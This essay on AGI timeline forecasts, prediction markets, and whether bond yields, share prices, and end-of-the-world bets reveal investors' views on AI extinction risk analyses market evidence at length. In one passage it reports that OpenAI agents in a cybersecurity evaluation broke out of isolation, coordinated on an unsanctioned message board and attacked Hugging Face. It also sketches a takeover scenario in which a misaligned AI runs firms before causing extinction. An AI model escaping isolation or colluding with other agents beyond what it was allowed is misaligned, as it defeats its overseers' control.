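Even a written definition needs someone to apply it. In Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, some traders thought an AGI should have to pass a long Turing test run by experts, and others thought it should be able to take over a remote worker's job. Then the market's creator deleted their account, and Manifold had to ask traders which rule to adopt. About three weeks later, someone posted a study on the market's page in which GPT-4.5 passed a short Turing test, with participants picking it as the human 73% of the time.

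Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released* leaves less room for argument because it uses a numerical score. A system must score more than 95% on a test with ten equally weighted categories of mental ability, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. Customers must also be able to use the system, and someone must run the test within six months of its release.

Polymarket settles disputes through a system called UMA. An approved proposer puts up a deposit and submits a result, and if somebody challenges it, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. ClearMarket classifies the AGI contract as one that relies on several sources but has no rule for choosing between them. If OpenAI made an ambiguous statement and newspapers reported it as a claim of AGI, traders would be betting partly on how the token holders would vote.

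### What waiting does to a price

A bet on a distant date ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 90% chance of happening within ten years, and the winning contract pays $1 at the end of that period. At 5% interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 61 cents today. A "yes" contract is therefore worth 0.9 × 61 = 55 cents today, and a "no" contract is worth 0.1 × 61 = 6 cents.

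The two contracts must cost $1 together, because one of them will pay $1. Buyers will offer only 61 cents for the pair, so nobody trades. If the last price was between 55 and 94 cents, it can stay there for years without anyone having a reason to correct it.

The same arithmetic applies to Kalshi's price of 73 cents for an announcement before 2031. If Kalshi paid no interest and everyone had to wait until the deadline, people would buy "yes" only if they put the chance above 91%, and "no" only if they put it below 66%. We could infer almost nothing from the price about the views of anyone in between.

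Kalshi avoids most of this problem by paying interest on open positions, which it began doing in 2024 at about 4% a year. At that rate, the range in which nobody wants to trade shrinks to 72–76%, although fees widen it by a cent or two on each side. Holders of "yes" are also paid as soon as a company makes the announcement. Polymarket began paying a similar reward in 2025, but only on selected long-running markets. Metaculus forecasters have no money tied up, but they also lose nothing by leaving an old forecast in place.

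Kalshi's prices strangely imply that a company becomes less likely to announce AGI as AI improves. They put the chance of an announcement at about 33% a year between June 2026 and the end of 2028. If no company has announced AGI by then, the chance drops to 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. Traders may think that any company willing to make the claim for publicity will do it early. A simpler explanation is that few people trade the later dates.

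Thin trading is a problem elsewhere. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in a week, more than a hundred times what Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract had attracted by June. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that the most important questions, unlike sports bets, tend to be distant, conditional or hard to settle.

A market with few traders can swing widely, as Manifold's main AGI market did. Its expected year for AGI was 2031 in spring 2025, 2036 by March 2026 and 2046 by May. The total amount traded was 1.1 million mana in both 2026 snapshots, so less than 100,000 mana of trading moved the forecast from 2036 to 2046. The expected year is also an average, so a small chance of a very late date can pull it far beyond the median.

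If AGI made traders richer, the price would understate the probability they assign to it, as with any asset that pays out in a boom. But the gap would be small if the contracts pay before most of the economic gains arrive, which is likely because they pay when AGI is announced. If consumption were 20% higher by then and σ were 1, a price of 73 cents would correspond to a probability of 76%. If traders instead feared losing their jobs to AGI, they would value the payment more, and the price would overstate the probability.

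### How well the forecasts have done

In February 2021, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI between 2035 and 2040, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). By February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Over those four years, which included the release of ChatGPT, forecasters moved the expected date five to ten years earlier. They later revised their forecast twice.

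| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Longterm Wiki, which saves copies of web pages, recorded the figures for February and March 2026. The forecast date for general AI moved back by three and a half years during 2025, then forward by almost three in 2026. The October 2026 forecast barely differed from the one in February 2025.

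No one can score the long-range forecasts yet, because no AI system has met their conditions for general AI. The forecast for weakly general AI is closer to being tested. In December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. By October 2026 the question was still open and the median had moved nine months later, so the earlier forecast was probably too early. However, forecasters expect the event to come after their median date half the time, so one miss is only weak evidence that they forecast badly.

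The rules may also be part of the explanation. One condition is passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. A system might be good enough to pass without anyone organizing the test.

Forecasters were far too cautious on a clearer question, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, people with strong forecasting records put the chance at about 2%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. A prediction of that success is the only one of five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) that came true. The other four set dates that were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger covers the most prominent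 public predictions by individuals, so it is weak evidence of how accurate markets or forecasting platforms are.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would master a well-defined task, and overestimated how quickly a single system would meet a list of requirements. This pattern is tentative because few questions have been settled. If it holds, it would matter for bond prices, because economic growth probably depends on AI doing many different jobs reliably.

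### Why bond yields suggest later dates

The Metaculus forecast gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving within about four years. Taken literally, this cannot be reconciled with bond yields under the 2023 model. If 30% growth or extinction followed immediately, even a 50% chance within five years would match those yields only if the real interest rate without AI were about −9.7%.

But the median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.41%, well below 30%, with a middle range of 3.38% to 11.6%. A very capable AI might do little for the economy at first. A comment under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* points out that an AI could pass a demanding Turing test and yet have little economic effect because of regulation or because it costs more than human labor. AI could also transform the economy while judges could still tell it from a person.

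To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose AGI arrives in November 2030, growth stays at 2% for five more years, and it then jumps to a new rate that lasts until a 30-year bond bought in December 2026 matures. The higher growth covers about 21 of the bond's 30 years. The second column uses the interest-rate rule with σ at 1. The third uses the cross-country estimate that real interest rates are about half a point higher for each extra point of growth.

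| Growth from late 2035 | Rise in the 30-year real rate, simple rule | Rise, cross-country estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.38% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 7.41% | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 11.6% | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 30% | 19.6 points | 9.8 points |

The 30-year real yield rose by 1.7 percentage points between November 2022 and December 2026. Under the cross-country estimate, that is almost as large a rise as we would see if investors expected AGI in 2030 followed by growth of 7.41%. AI may have caused little of the rise, but yields are roughly consistent with bond investors holding the Metaculus median view on both the date of AGI and the growth that follows. Uncertainty about the date and the growth rate would reduce the required rise further. Most of the apparent conflict between the forecasts and bond yields therefore comes from comparing a forecast of AI capability with a price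 that depends on economic growth.

Only 35 people made the growth forecast, while 1,900 forecast the arrival date, and the 35 may not be typical of the larger group. Another 28 forecasters expected 39.7% of the US population covered by employment statistics to have jobs five years after AGI, down from about 60% today. If displaced workers saved more because they feared for their incomes, as in Maresca's 2026 model, yields could stay low even with faster growth.

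Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question used identical rules but had only 23 traders, and its expected date was early 2036, while the Metaculus median has ranged from 2030 to 2033 since early 2025. Part of that gap exists because Manifold's date is an average rather than a median. People who choose to forecast AGI also probably follow AI more closely than pension fund managers do, and may have become interested in the subject because they expect AGI soon.

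Forecasters and bond investors may still disagree about growth. Under the simple rule, someone who accepts both Metaculus medians should expect real yields well above today's 3.3%, and so has a reason to sell long-term bonds. A Kalshi bet that a company will announce AGI is not a way to act on that view, because it pays the same whether growth afterwards is 2% or 30%.

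## Whether asset prices can show that alignment will succeed

In November 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in a Bloomberg column (reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, 2023) that the risk of AI doom "does not show up in market prices". Investors were not demanding an especially high extra return for taking risks, and most economic variables were within their normal ranges. Cowen thought that if AI were going to end the world, pessimists could probably profit for a time beforehand by shorting shares and betting on bigger price swings. Few experienced traders were making those bets. When he asked AI pessimists whether they had changed their investments, they almost always said no.

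Cowen argues in his column that calm market prices are evidence against a catastrophe, and that pessimists who don't bet on a crash don't fully believe their own forecasts. Both claims depend on whether such a bet would pay out while the winner could still use the money.

### Shorting the market before a catastrophe

The science writer Tom Chivers objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller risk that AI kills everyone, which would make it pointless. Cowen quoted this reply in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026) and suggested that Chivers keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options. Such an option is the right to sell an asset, until a set date, at a fixed price below today's. It is cheap but pays only after a large fall.

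Suppose a share index stands at $100, and a put that lets its owner sell at $70 within a year costs $1. If the index falls to $40, the put pays $30. An investor who spent $5,000 on these puts would then receive $150,000. If the index rose instead, she would lose only the $5,000. This answers the first half of Chivers's objection, because he could buy the puts without giving up the gains from the boom.

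The second half is harder to answer. The put's owner benefits only if shares fall before it expires and the owner lives long enough to spend the money. Cowen thinks most bad scenarios include "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe" at which pessimists could take their profits. How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is to begin that way.

Suppose the investor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% a year. If every catastrophe begins with a crash to $40, AI adds 60 cents to the average payout of each put. If only one in ten does, AI adds 6 cents. Sellers of puts usually charge more than the average payout, so assume ordinary crashes account for 70 cents of the $1 price. The put is then worth $1.30 to an investor who expects every catastrophe to begin with a crash, and 76 cents to one who expects only one in ten to.

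Cowen adds that if markets are bad at pricing distant risks, pessimists have even more reason to buy puts. This holds only if other investors eventually notice the risk. Otherwise the puts keep expiring worthless, and a pessimist who spends $10,000 a year on them loses $200,000 over 20 years.

Rohit makes the same point about persuasion on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. He argues that anyone who refuses to bet on a crash must believe both that she is right and that she can't convince other people in time. He at first doubted that this was a reasonable position, but eventually conceded that no market bet works for someone who expects extinction to come without detectable warning.

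A delay between losing control of AI and extinction might not help a short seller. Growiec and Prettner distinguish extinction immediately after an AI takeover from extinction that comes later, for example once a misaligned system gains a new ability. If the system ran companies profitably during the delay and nobody suspected anything, share prices could rise until extinction.

Cowen's challenge is much stronger against people who expect a slow crisis. Someone who predicts several years of mass unemployment, or a series of worsening accidents, should expect other investors to become frightened while money is still useful. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a blog post that imagined a 2028 in which AI pushed unemployment above 10%, consumption collapsed and a financial crisis followed. The post briefly shook Wall Street and sent software shares down, according to The Irish Times'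 *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Cowen dismissed the post as "incorrect right off the bat", but the reaction supports his view that fear can move prices long before a disaster.

Investors would survive the Citrini scenario, and they could guess which companies would suffer most. Similarly, Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, shares did worse if a company had its headquarters in a city that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. No city would be safer if everyone died, so no comparison of this kind could reveal that investors fear extinction.

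### What pessimists' own investments show

Many people who worry about AI have bet heavily on rising prices. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied to Cowen that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole stock market rises quickly. Like optimists, they expect AI to become extremely powerful, but disagree with them about what happens next. Yglesias argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble".

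Cowen does not accept such bets as evidence, because shares earn a normal return even if their buyer is wrong about AI. He has a point, since someone could own Nvidia shares whether they fear extinction or find the idea absurd. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

But the absence of puts is not much better as evidence. Someone who expects either a boom or sudden death has no use for puts, even if her beliefs are sincere. Those beliefs should instead affect how much she saves and borrows. Chow and colleagues mention one person who bet on higher interest rates, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that he had shorted 30-year government bonds. Even that bet is not specific evidence of a fear of extinction, since it also pays if investors come to expect a boom.

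Cowen's claim about calm markets has a similar weakness. Extinction would make every asset worthless, so a 2% yearly risk of it would add two percentage points to the return that investors require from both shares and bonds, leaving the equity premium unchanged. It would not make put options expensive either, because nobody would be alive to collect on them. An ordinary equity premium and ordinary option prices are therefore evidence that investors do not fear a severe crisis with survivors, but not evidence about sudden extinction, since that risk would instead change the level of interest rates and share prices.

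### Why real interest rates do not separate the outcomes

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the risk of extinction from ordinary mortality. In its model, a purely selfish person discounts the future at a yearly rate of m + M, where m is her own chance of dying and M is the chance of human extinction. A family whose births replace its deaths discounts the future at M alone. Growiec and Prettner warn that people easily dismiss a risk that has never materialized, and a risk that investors dismiss adds nothing to interest rates.

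If investors do take the risk seriously, it looks the same as faster growth. Suppose they come to believe that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out within 20 years. The yield on a 20-year bond must rise by

−ln(0.8) / 20 = 1.1 percentage points a year

to compensate them. If σ is 1, the yield would rise by the same amount if they expected safe AI to increase growth from 2% to 3.1%.

In the 2023 post's model, the odds of alignment have little effect on long-term interest rates if aligned AI would bring explosive growth. Raising the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100%, with the dates of arrival unchanged, increases the 30-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Most of a 30-year bond's value comes from the 37% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the time the bond matures. Futures with safe AI add only as much value as raising that chance by about six percentage points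 would. If AI is certain to kill everyone, this added value disappears and the bond's price falls by about a seventh, which is equivalent to half a percentage point a year over 30 years.

A more realistic change of opinion would be very hard to detect in yields. If investors raised their estimate of the chance of misalignment from 15% to 25%, which people working on alignment would consider a big change, the 30-year rate would rise by about five basis points, and yields often move that much in a day.

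The result depends on the assumption that growth jumps to 30%. If growth after AI's arrival were 7.41%, the median Metaculus forecast, people would still value the bond's payment in the safe futures, so misalignment would destroy much more of the bond's value. With the other assumptions unchanged, the same increase in the probability of misalignment, from 0% to 100%, would raise the 30-year rate by about two percentage points.

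So real rates are sometimes sensitive to alignment. But if they rose by two percentage points, an observer could not tell whether investors had lost confidence in alignment or had come to expect safe AI to arrive sooner or raise growth more.

Even a perfect measure of the extinction hazard would not give the odds of alignment. The hazard is roughly

h = a × m

where a is now the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives and m is the chance that it is misaligned. A hazard of 0.5% a year could mean a 5% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of misalignment, or a 1% chance of arrival and a 50% chance of misalignment. In the first case, investors expect AI soon and are fairly confident that alignment will succeed. In the second, they expect it much later and think success is a coin toss.

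### Comparing two payments on the same date

Andrews and Farboodi use a test that compares the prices of two assets that pay on the same date, so the probability of extinction cancels out. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond that pays in ten years costs $60 and an inflation-protected one costs $80. If investors then see a 20% chance of extinction before the payment date, and nothing else changes, each bond loses 20% of its value, and the prices fall to $48 and $64. Both yields rise by more than two percentage points, but the ordinary bond still costs three quarters as much as the inflation-protected one.

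In general, for payoffs Y and Y′ on the same date,

price of Y / price of Y′ = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

where M is again the stochastic discount factor. The ratio depends only on futures in which M is above zero, because the chance of ending up in one of those futures multiplies both prices and cancels.

Andrews and Farboodi applied this to ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS around the 30 model releases. The ratio hardly changed at short maturities, but at longer ones ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS. The change was marginally significant from nine years onward and more significant at longer maturities. A change only in the probability of extinction should not have affected the ratio, so it cannot explain the whole movement in yields. Andrews and Farboodi call this a strong rejection, which seems too confident for results that are only marginally significant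 at some maturities.

The most likely reason for the change is that investors expected lower inflation in the long run. Around the 17 releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier, expected inflation fell only at long maturities. It also fell around the 13 releases that moved the forecast later, but most at short maturities.

The test has a further limit when the danger comes from AI itself. If investors decide that advanced AI is more likely to kill everyone, they take probability away from the futures in which it would have brought a boom, not from all futures equally. Suppose a boom and an ordinary future are equally likely at first. People in the boom are twice as rich, so purchasing power is worth half as much to them. Consumer prices stay flat in the boom and double in the ordinary future, so a bond that pays a fixed $1 buys half as much in the ordinary future as in the boom.

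| Chance of boom, ordinary future, extinction | Price of inflation-protected bond | Price of ordinary bond | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The last two rows have the same chance of extinction, but the ratio changes only in the last one. The table, read from bottom to top, describes investors becoming confident that AI will be safe. Both bonds rise in price, the ordinary bond by more, so their yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi found this pattern around model releases. Good news about alignment could therefore explain their result, but only if investors also think that an AI boom would keep inflation low. A fall in expected inflation and real rates would produce the same pattern, and nothing in the bond data favors the alignment explanation over this simpler one.

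The test also cannot measure how likely investors think extinction is, because that probability has dropped out of the ratio. It cannot distinguish extinction from limitless abundance either, because M is zero in both.

Comparing the prices of AI shares and other shares does not solve the problem, because a risk of extinction and a less likely singularity both narrow the gap. In *Hedging the Singularity*, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity makes AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to dividends, but only 1.7 times as expensive if one singularity in five causes extinction. AI shares would also be 1.7 times as expensive if the singularity were safe but had a yearly chance somewhere between 0.5% and 1%.

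### What each outcome should do to yields and shares

Yields and share prices together give more information than either alone. The table below starts from impatience of 2%, ordinary growth of 2% and σ of 1, which imply a real yield of 4% and share prices of 50 times dividends. Each row shows what happens when investors adopt a new belief that moves the yield by one percentage point.

| New belief | Real yield | Price-dividend ratio, all shares | AI companies' shares |
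|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI will add one point to yearly growth | Up 1 point | 50 (no change) | Up, if the companies keep enough of the profits |
| 1% yearly chance of extinction | Up 1 point | 33 (down by a third) | Down |
| 1% yearly chance of a disaster with survivors | Down 1 point | 40 (down by a fifth) | Down in a general crash, up if AI companies gain from it |
| AI will disappoint and growth will be one point lower | Down 1 point | 50 (no change) | Down |

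The table assumes that the government repays its debts in any future with survivors and that everyone shares equally in gains and losses. Dividends grow at the same pace as consumption except in the disaster, which halves consumption and cuts dividends by three quarters. Dividends fall further because companies' profits usually drop by more than people's spending in a slump. If dividends only halved too, the ratio would stay at 50, because money is worth more to people when they are poorer, and this would offset the fall in dividends.

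The extinction row follows from the formula for share prices. When σ is 1, the price-dividend ratio is 1/(ρ + h), so a 1% hazard lowers it from 1/0.02 to 1/0.03, a fall of one third. Chow and colleagues argued that high prices for AI companies "could not be informative of the risk of unaligned AI". That is right if it means that a high price cannot measure the risk, but a risk of extinction should still lower share prices.

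Share prices can therefore give a rough upper limit on how likely investors think extinction is, which is the strongest argument for Cowen's claim that calm markets are reassuring. If buybacks were as large as dividends, shareholders in the S&P 500 were receiving about 2.1% a year in May 2026. If σ is 1 and impatience is 1%, the yearly hazard can be at most 1.1%, or about a 10% chance of extinction per decade. Investors with these preferences would not pay such prices if they believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

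If σ is below 1, however, the ceiling is higher, because hopes of a safe boom raise share prices and can hide the effect of extinction fears. With σ at 0.8 and expected growth of 5%, the hazard could be one percentage point higher at the same share price. Investors who expected AI to bring either great wealth or extinction could therefore price shares much as they would if they expected neither.

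Rising yields and falling share prices do not by themselves show that investors see a higher risk of extinction. Extinction is the only row in the table with both, but that result requires σ to be no higher than 1. If σ is 2, shares start at 25 times dividends, and either an extra percentage point of safe growth or a 1% extinction hazard lowers the ratio to 20. Yields rise by two points for growth and one for extinction, but an observer who doesn't know how much growth investors expect cannot use that difference to tell them apart. Central banks can also cause yields to rise and share prices to fall, as happened in 2022 when the Federal Reserve fought inflation.

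The evidence from model releases does not fit any row well. Yields fell, but Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually, apart from brief periods early in the window. Lower yields and an unchanged stock market would match the row for disappointing AI, but yields fell mainly around releases that showed faster progress, and disappointment should have lowered Nvidia's share price. There is no sign that the releases made investors more afraid of extinction, since that would have raised yields and lowered share prices.

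### How prices moved after safety news

News about AI safety should be a better test than a model release, because it bears more directly on whether people can control AI. But three events in the second half of 2026 show that such news is difficult to use.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". If the break-in had made investors fear extinction, real yields should have risen and share prices fallen. If investors had expected governments to respond by slowing AI development, both yields and AI share prices should have fallen.

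Real yields rose for a time that month, but tensions in the Middle East were also affecting them. Semiconductor shares fell, but the fall coincided with the forced sales by Aschenbrenner's fund, and the S&P 500 soon reached a record high. The facts of the break-in also emerged over several weeks, so there is no single day on which to look for a reaction. None of these price changes can be attributed to the break-in, and the record high does not show that investors thought it harmless.

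The "AI scare" of October had a clearer effect on prices, but it was not about safety. On 15 October, two reports showed higher inflation than expected, which would normally push yields up. But the ten-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points and the 30-year yield by ten, while the two-year yield fell only slightly. Yardeni thinks bond investors were worried that the AI investment boom might not last. That week, bonds issued by the cloud company CoreWeave fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and other data center debt also lost value. The research firm Gartner estimated that data center operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but projected that they would get $3.6 trillion.

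This matches the row for disappointing AI. Fear of extinction is a poor explanation because it would have raised yields. Fear of a financial crisis is harder to rule out, since it would also lead investors to prefer Treasury bonds to data center debt. The larger fall in long-term yields fits both disappointing AI and fear of a crisis. These were nominal yields, so lower expected inflation could in principle explain some of the fall, but it would be strange for investors to expect lower inflation in response to high inflation figures.

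On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Such a delay should lower real yields if it postpones a boom, and also if it makes extinction less likely. Yields alone therefore could not show whether investors thought the delay had made AI safer or had only postponed it. Share prices could help distinguish the two, since postponing a boom should hurt AI companies' shares and reducing the risk of extinction should help shares in general.

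Any effect on yields would have been tiny, though. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% at some point in the next 30 years, each year of delay would lower the 30-year real rate by about 0.8 percentage points. A six-week delay across the whole industry would lower it by nine basis points. But Anthropic's competitors did not have to wait. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that its decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which would lower the rate by about half a basis point.

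The 30-year real yield rose from 3.28% on 2 December to 3.31% on 3 December, when bond traders were waiting for the monthly jobs report. A three-basis-point change is well within the normal daily range and cannot be attributed to Anthropic's announcement three days earlier.

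## Bets, insurance and other contracts on AI catastrophe

Bond and share prices respond to too many things to show whether investors expect AI to be safe, so several people have designed contracts for that purpose. The most obvious one, which pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by a certain date, fails because nobody would be left to collect.

### Markets on extinction

In a market on human extinction, a "yes" share is worth nothing to its owner, however likely extinction is. A "no" share pays $1 if humanity survives, so it works like a bond. If savers can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in four years is worth about 82 cents today. A saver who puts the chance of extinction at 50% should pay as much for "no" as one who puts it at zero, because money in the bank would be equally useless after extinction.

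A "yes" share and a "no" share together cost $1, so "yes" can trade at 18% even when nobody expects extinction. In a market that closes in 2100, "yes" could trade at 97%.

Manifold's play-money prices are far below that ceiling. The tracking page *Manifold Creator* listed James Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. Buying "no" at 86% and holding until 2100 returns 16% over 73 years, or 0.2% a year. A buyer can earn more only by selling early, after other traders have changed their minds. The pseudonymous trader Scrooge McDuck concluded in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that these prices "trade more like opinion polls".

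In October 2025, by contrast, 76 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 2% on the 2024 question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* A month later, the forecast on a 2017 Metaculus question about human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%.

Such forecasts can also contradict one another for years. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, one trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of weakly general AI to the death of the last survivors, and got a 3.6% chance that AI would cause extinction by about 2030. At the time, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at only 1.4%.

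### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect after winning, so in January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 in advance to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms.

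The bet is a 13-year loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. Suppose Yudkowsky would consider 3% a year above inflation a fair price for borrowing if extinction were impossible. At that rate, $100 grows to $147 in 13 years. If q is the chance of extinction, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − q), so he breaks even when

q = 1 − 147/200 = 27%

Greg Colbourn, an investor who expects AI to cause extinction soon, has accepted two similar bets with much shorter terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes the larger one, made in 2024 with Vasco, a donor to animal charities. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the other.

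| Pessimist | Receives | Repays, adjusted for inflation | Implied real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | 5.5% | 27% |
| Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after the end of 2027 | 21% | 44% |
| Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | at least 19% | about 44% |

These break-even figures would reveal beliefs only if the pessimist could not borrow elsewhere. A bank cannot collect after extinction either, so if one had offered Yudkowsky $100 at 3%, he would owe it $147 in exactly the futures in which he owes Caplan $200. The bank loan would be cheaper whatever he believed. Caplan calls the bet "primarily" one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. He would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it did.

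Colbourn could have borrowed against his cryptocurrency at about 10% and repaid roughly €14,200, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. He explained that the rate on such loans might rise, that banks had refused him because he lacked a steady income, and that his "major motivation" was to show how seriously he took the danger. He thought extinction before the repayment date was about as likely as not, which is consistent with accepting the bet, but he was also paying for publicity.

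The borrower may also default. If Colbourn had set aside €20,000 as a guarantee, he would have had less money to use before the end of 2027 than if he had never bet. He wanted to give the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, so repayment depended on his other assets and his word. Vasco calculated that he needed to recover 60% of the promised sum to match a 5% return on shares, and he expected to recover 90%. An observer would have to separate the risk of default from the chance of extinction before drawing any conclusion from the 21%.

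These bets depend on human survival, which is possible without successful alignment. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on Earth's surface in 2030, even if AI has taken control of everything else.

### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson looked for something people could trade now that would keep its value until shortly before a catastrophe. His *Refuge Markets* proposes tickets to a shelter stocked with food and power. The price of a ticket for a given date should rise with the chance that its holder will need shelter then.

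The price of a refuge ticket would also rise if people became richer or interest rates fell. Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with an equally plain hotel that offers no protection, and measures danger by how many hotel tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could support 36 people for four years.

Suppose a week at the hotel costs $1,000 and a week in the refuge costs $2,000. If a place in the refuge would be worth $10 million to its holder in a disaster, the extra $1,000 implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster that week. If the place would be worth only $1 million, the chance is 1 in 1,000. A single price is therefore hard to interpret, but comparing prices is easier. If refuge tickets valid only during a pause in AI development cost $1,500, the extra payment falls from $1,000 to $500, so traders think a pause would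 halve the danger.

A commenter objected that governments would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that prices remain useful if there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honor its tickets, and that confiscation would distort a comparison between policies only if it were more likely under one of them. His reply is convincing for a policy such as geoengineering, the example he used, but less convincing for a pause in AI development, which would itself expand the government's powers.

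A bigger difficulty is that the refuge could save people from a pandemic, but probably not from an AI system capable of killing everyone outside it. If traders feared such a system, they would pay no more for the refuge than for the hotel, the same as if they feared nothing.

*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that markets do little to correct people who ignore the danger of a rare disaster, because a trader who rightly fears one profits only when it comes, as with put options on a crash.

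### Smaller disasters and warning signs

Another approach is to price contracts on disasters that leave survivors and extrapolate to worse ones. Hanson (2007) observes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which larger disasters become rarer at a steady rate. If AI disasters also followed a power law, the price of a contract on a moderate one would imply a probability for the worst.

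Hanson's *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* tries this with a model by the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who used US financial and economic data from 1947 to 2008 to estimate what investors believed about sudden destruction of capital. In their model, the chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a share L of all capital within T years is

1 − e^(−λT(1 − L)^α)

where λ is the number of shocks of any size per year, 0.734, and α measures how quickly larger shocks become rarer. Prices implied an α of 23.17. Another study, which used actual slumps in consumption, put it at 6.27. Hanson calculated the chances over 200 years with both.

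| Capital destroyed | α from prices | α from past slumps |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 0.0016% | 85% |
| More than 80% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% |
| More than 95% | practically zero | 1 in a million |

Hanson asked how likely extinction could be if investors saw almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. But the chance of losing half of capital ranges from negligible to 85% depending on which estimate of α is right, so the method is already unreliable for losses far smaller than extinction. He also acknowledged that the largest disasters may not follow the same pattern as small ones. Losing control of AI would be a different kind of event from a recession, and postwar share prices provide no evidence about how often it happens.

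Contracts on AI disasters themselves would avoid part of this problem, but few people trade them. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, eight traders put the chance at 3% before 2030 and gave 22% to "never" (meaning not before 2100). In another Manifold market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, seven traders put the chance at 5%. A comment there, apparently by Yudkowsky, points out that in most such cases AI kills everyone, so the contract can pay out only in the "relatively narrower" case where AI stops at half a billion deaths.

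People do bet real money on other dangers. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket useful for monitoring risks, with $3.8 billion in trading. Shipping companies and energy traders, for example, can use prices from markets on the Iran war. But platforms may not allow markets on the grimmest subjects. Polymarket removed a market on a nuclear detonation within hours, after nearly a million dollars of trading, as 404 Media reported in *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

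Even if contracts on AI accidents were heavily traded, estimating extinction risk from their prices would also require the probability that an accident of that size leads to extinction. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a highly uncertain Metaculus estimate of a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. Past disasters can't be used to test that figure. Small accidents could even lower the risk of extinction if they frighten governments into stricter controls.

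### Contracts that depend on a policy or on survival

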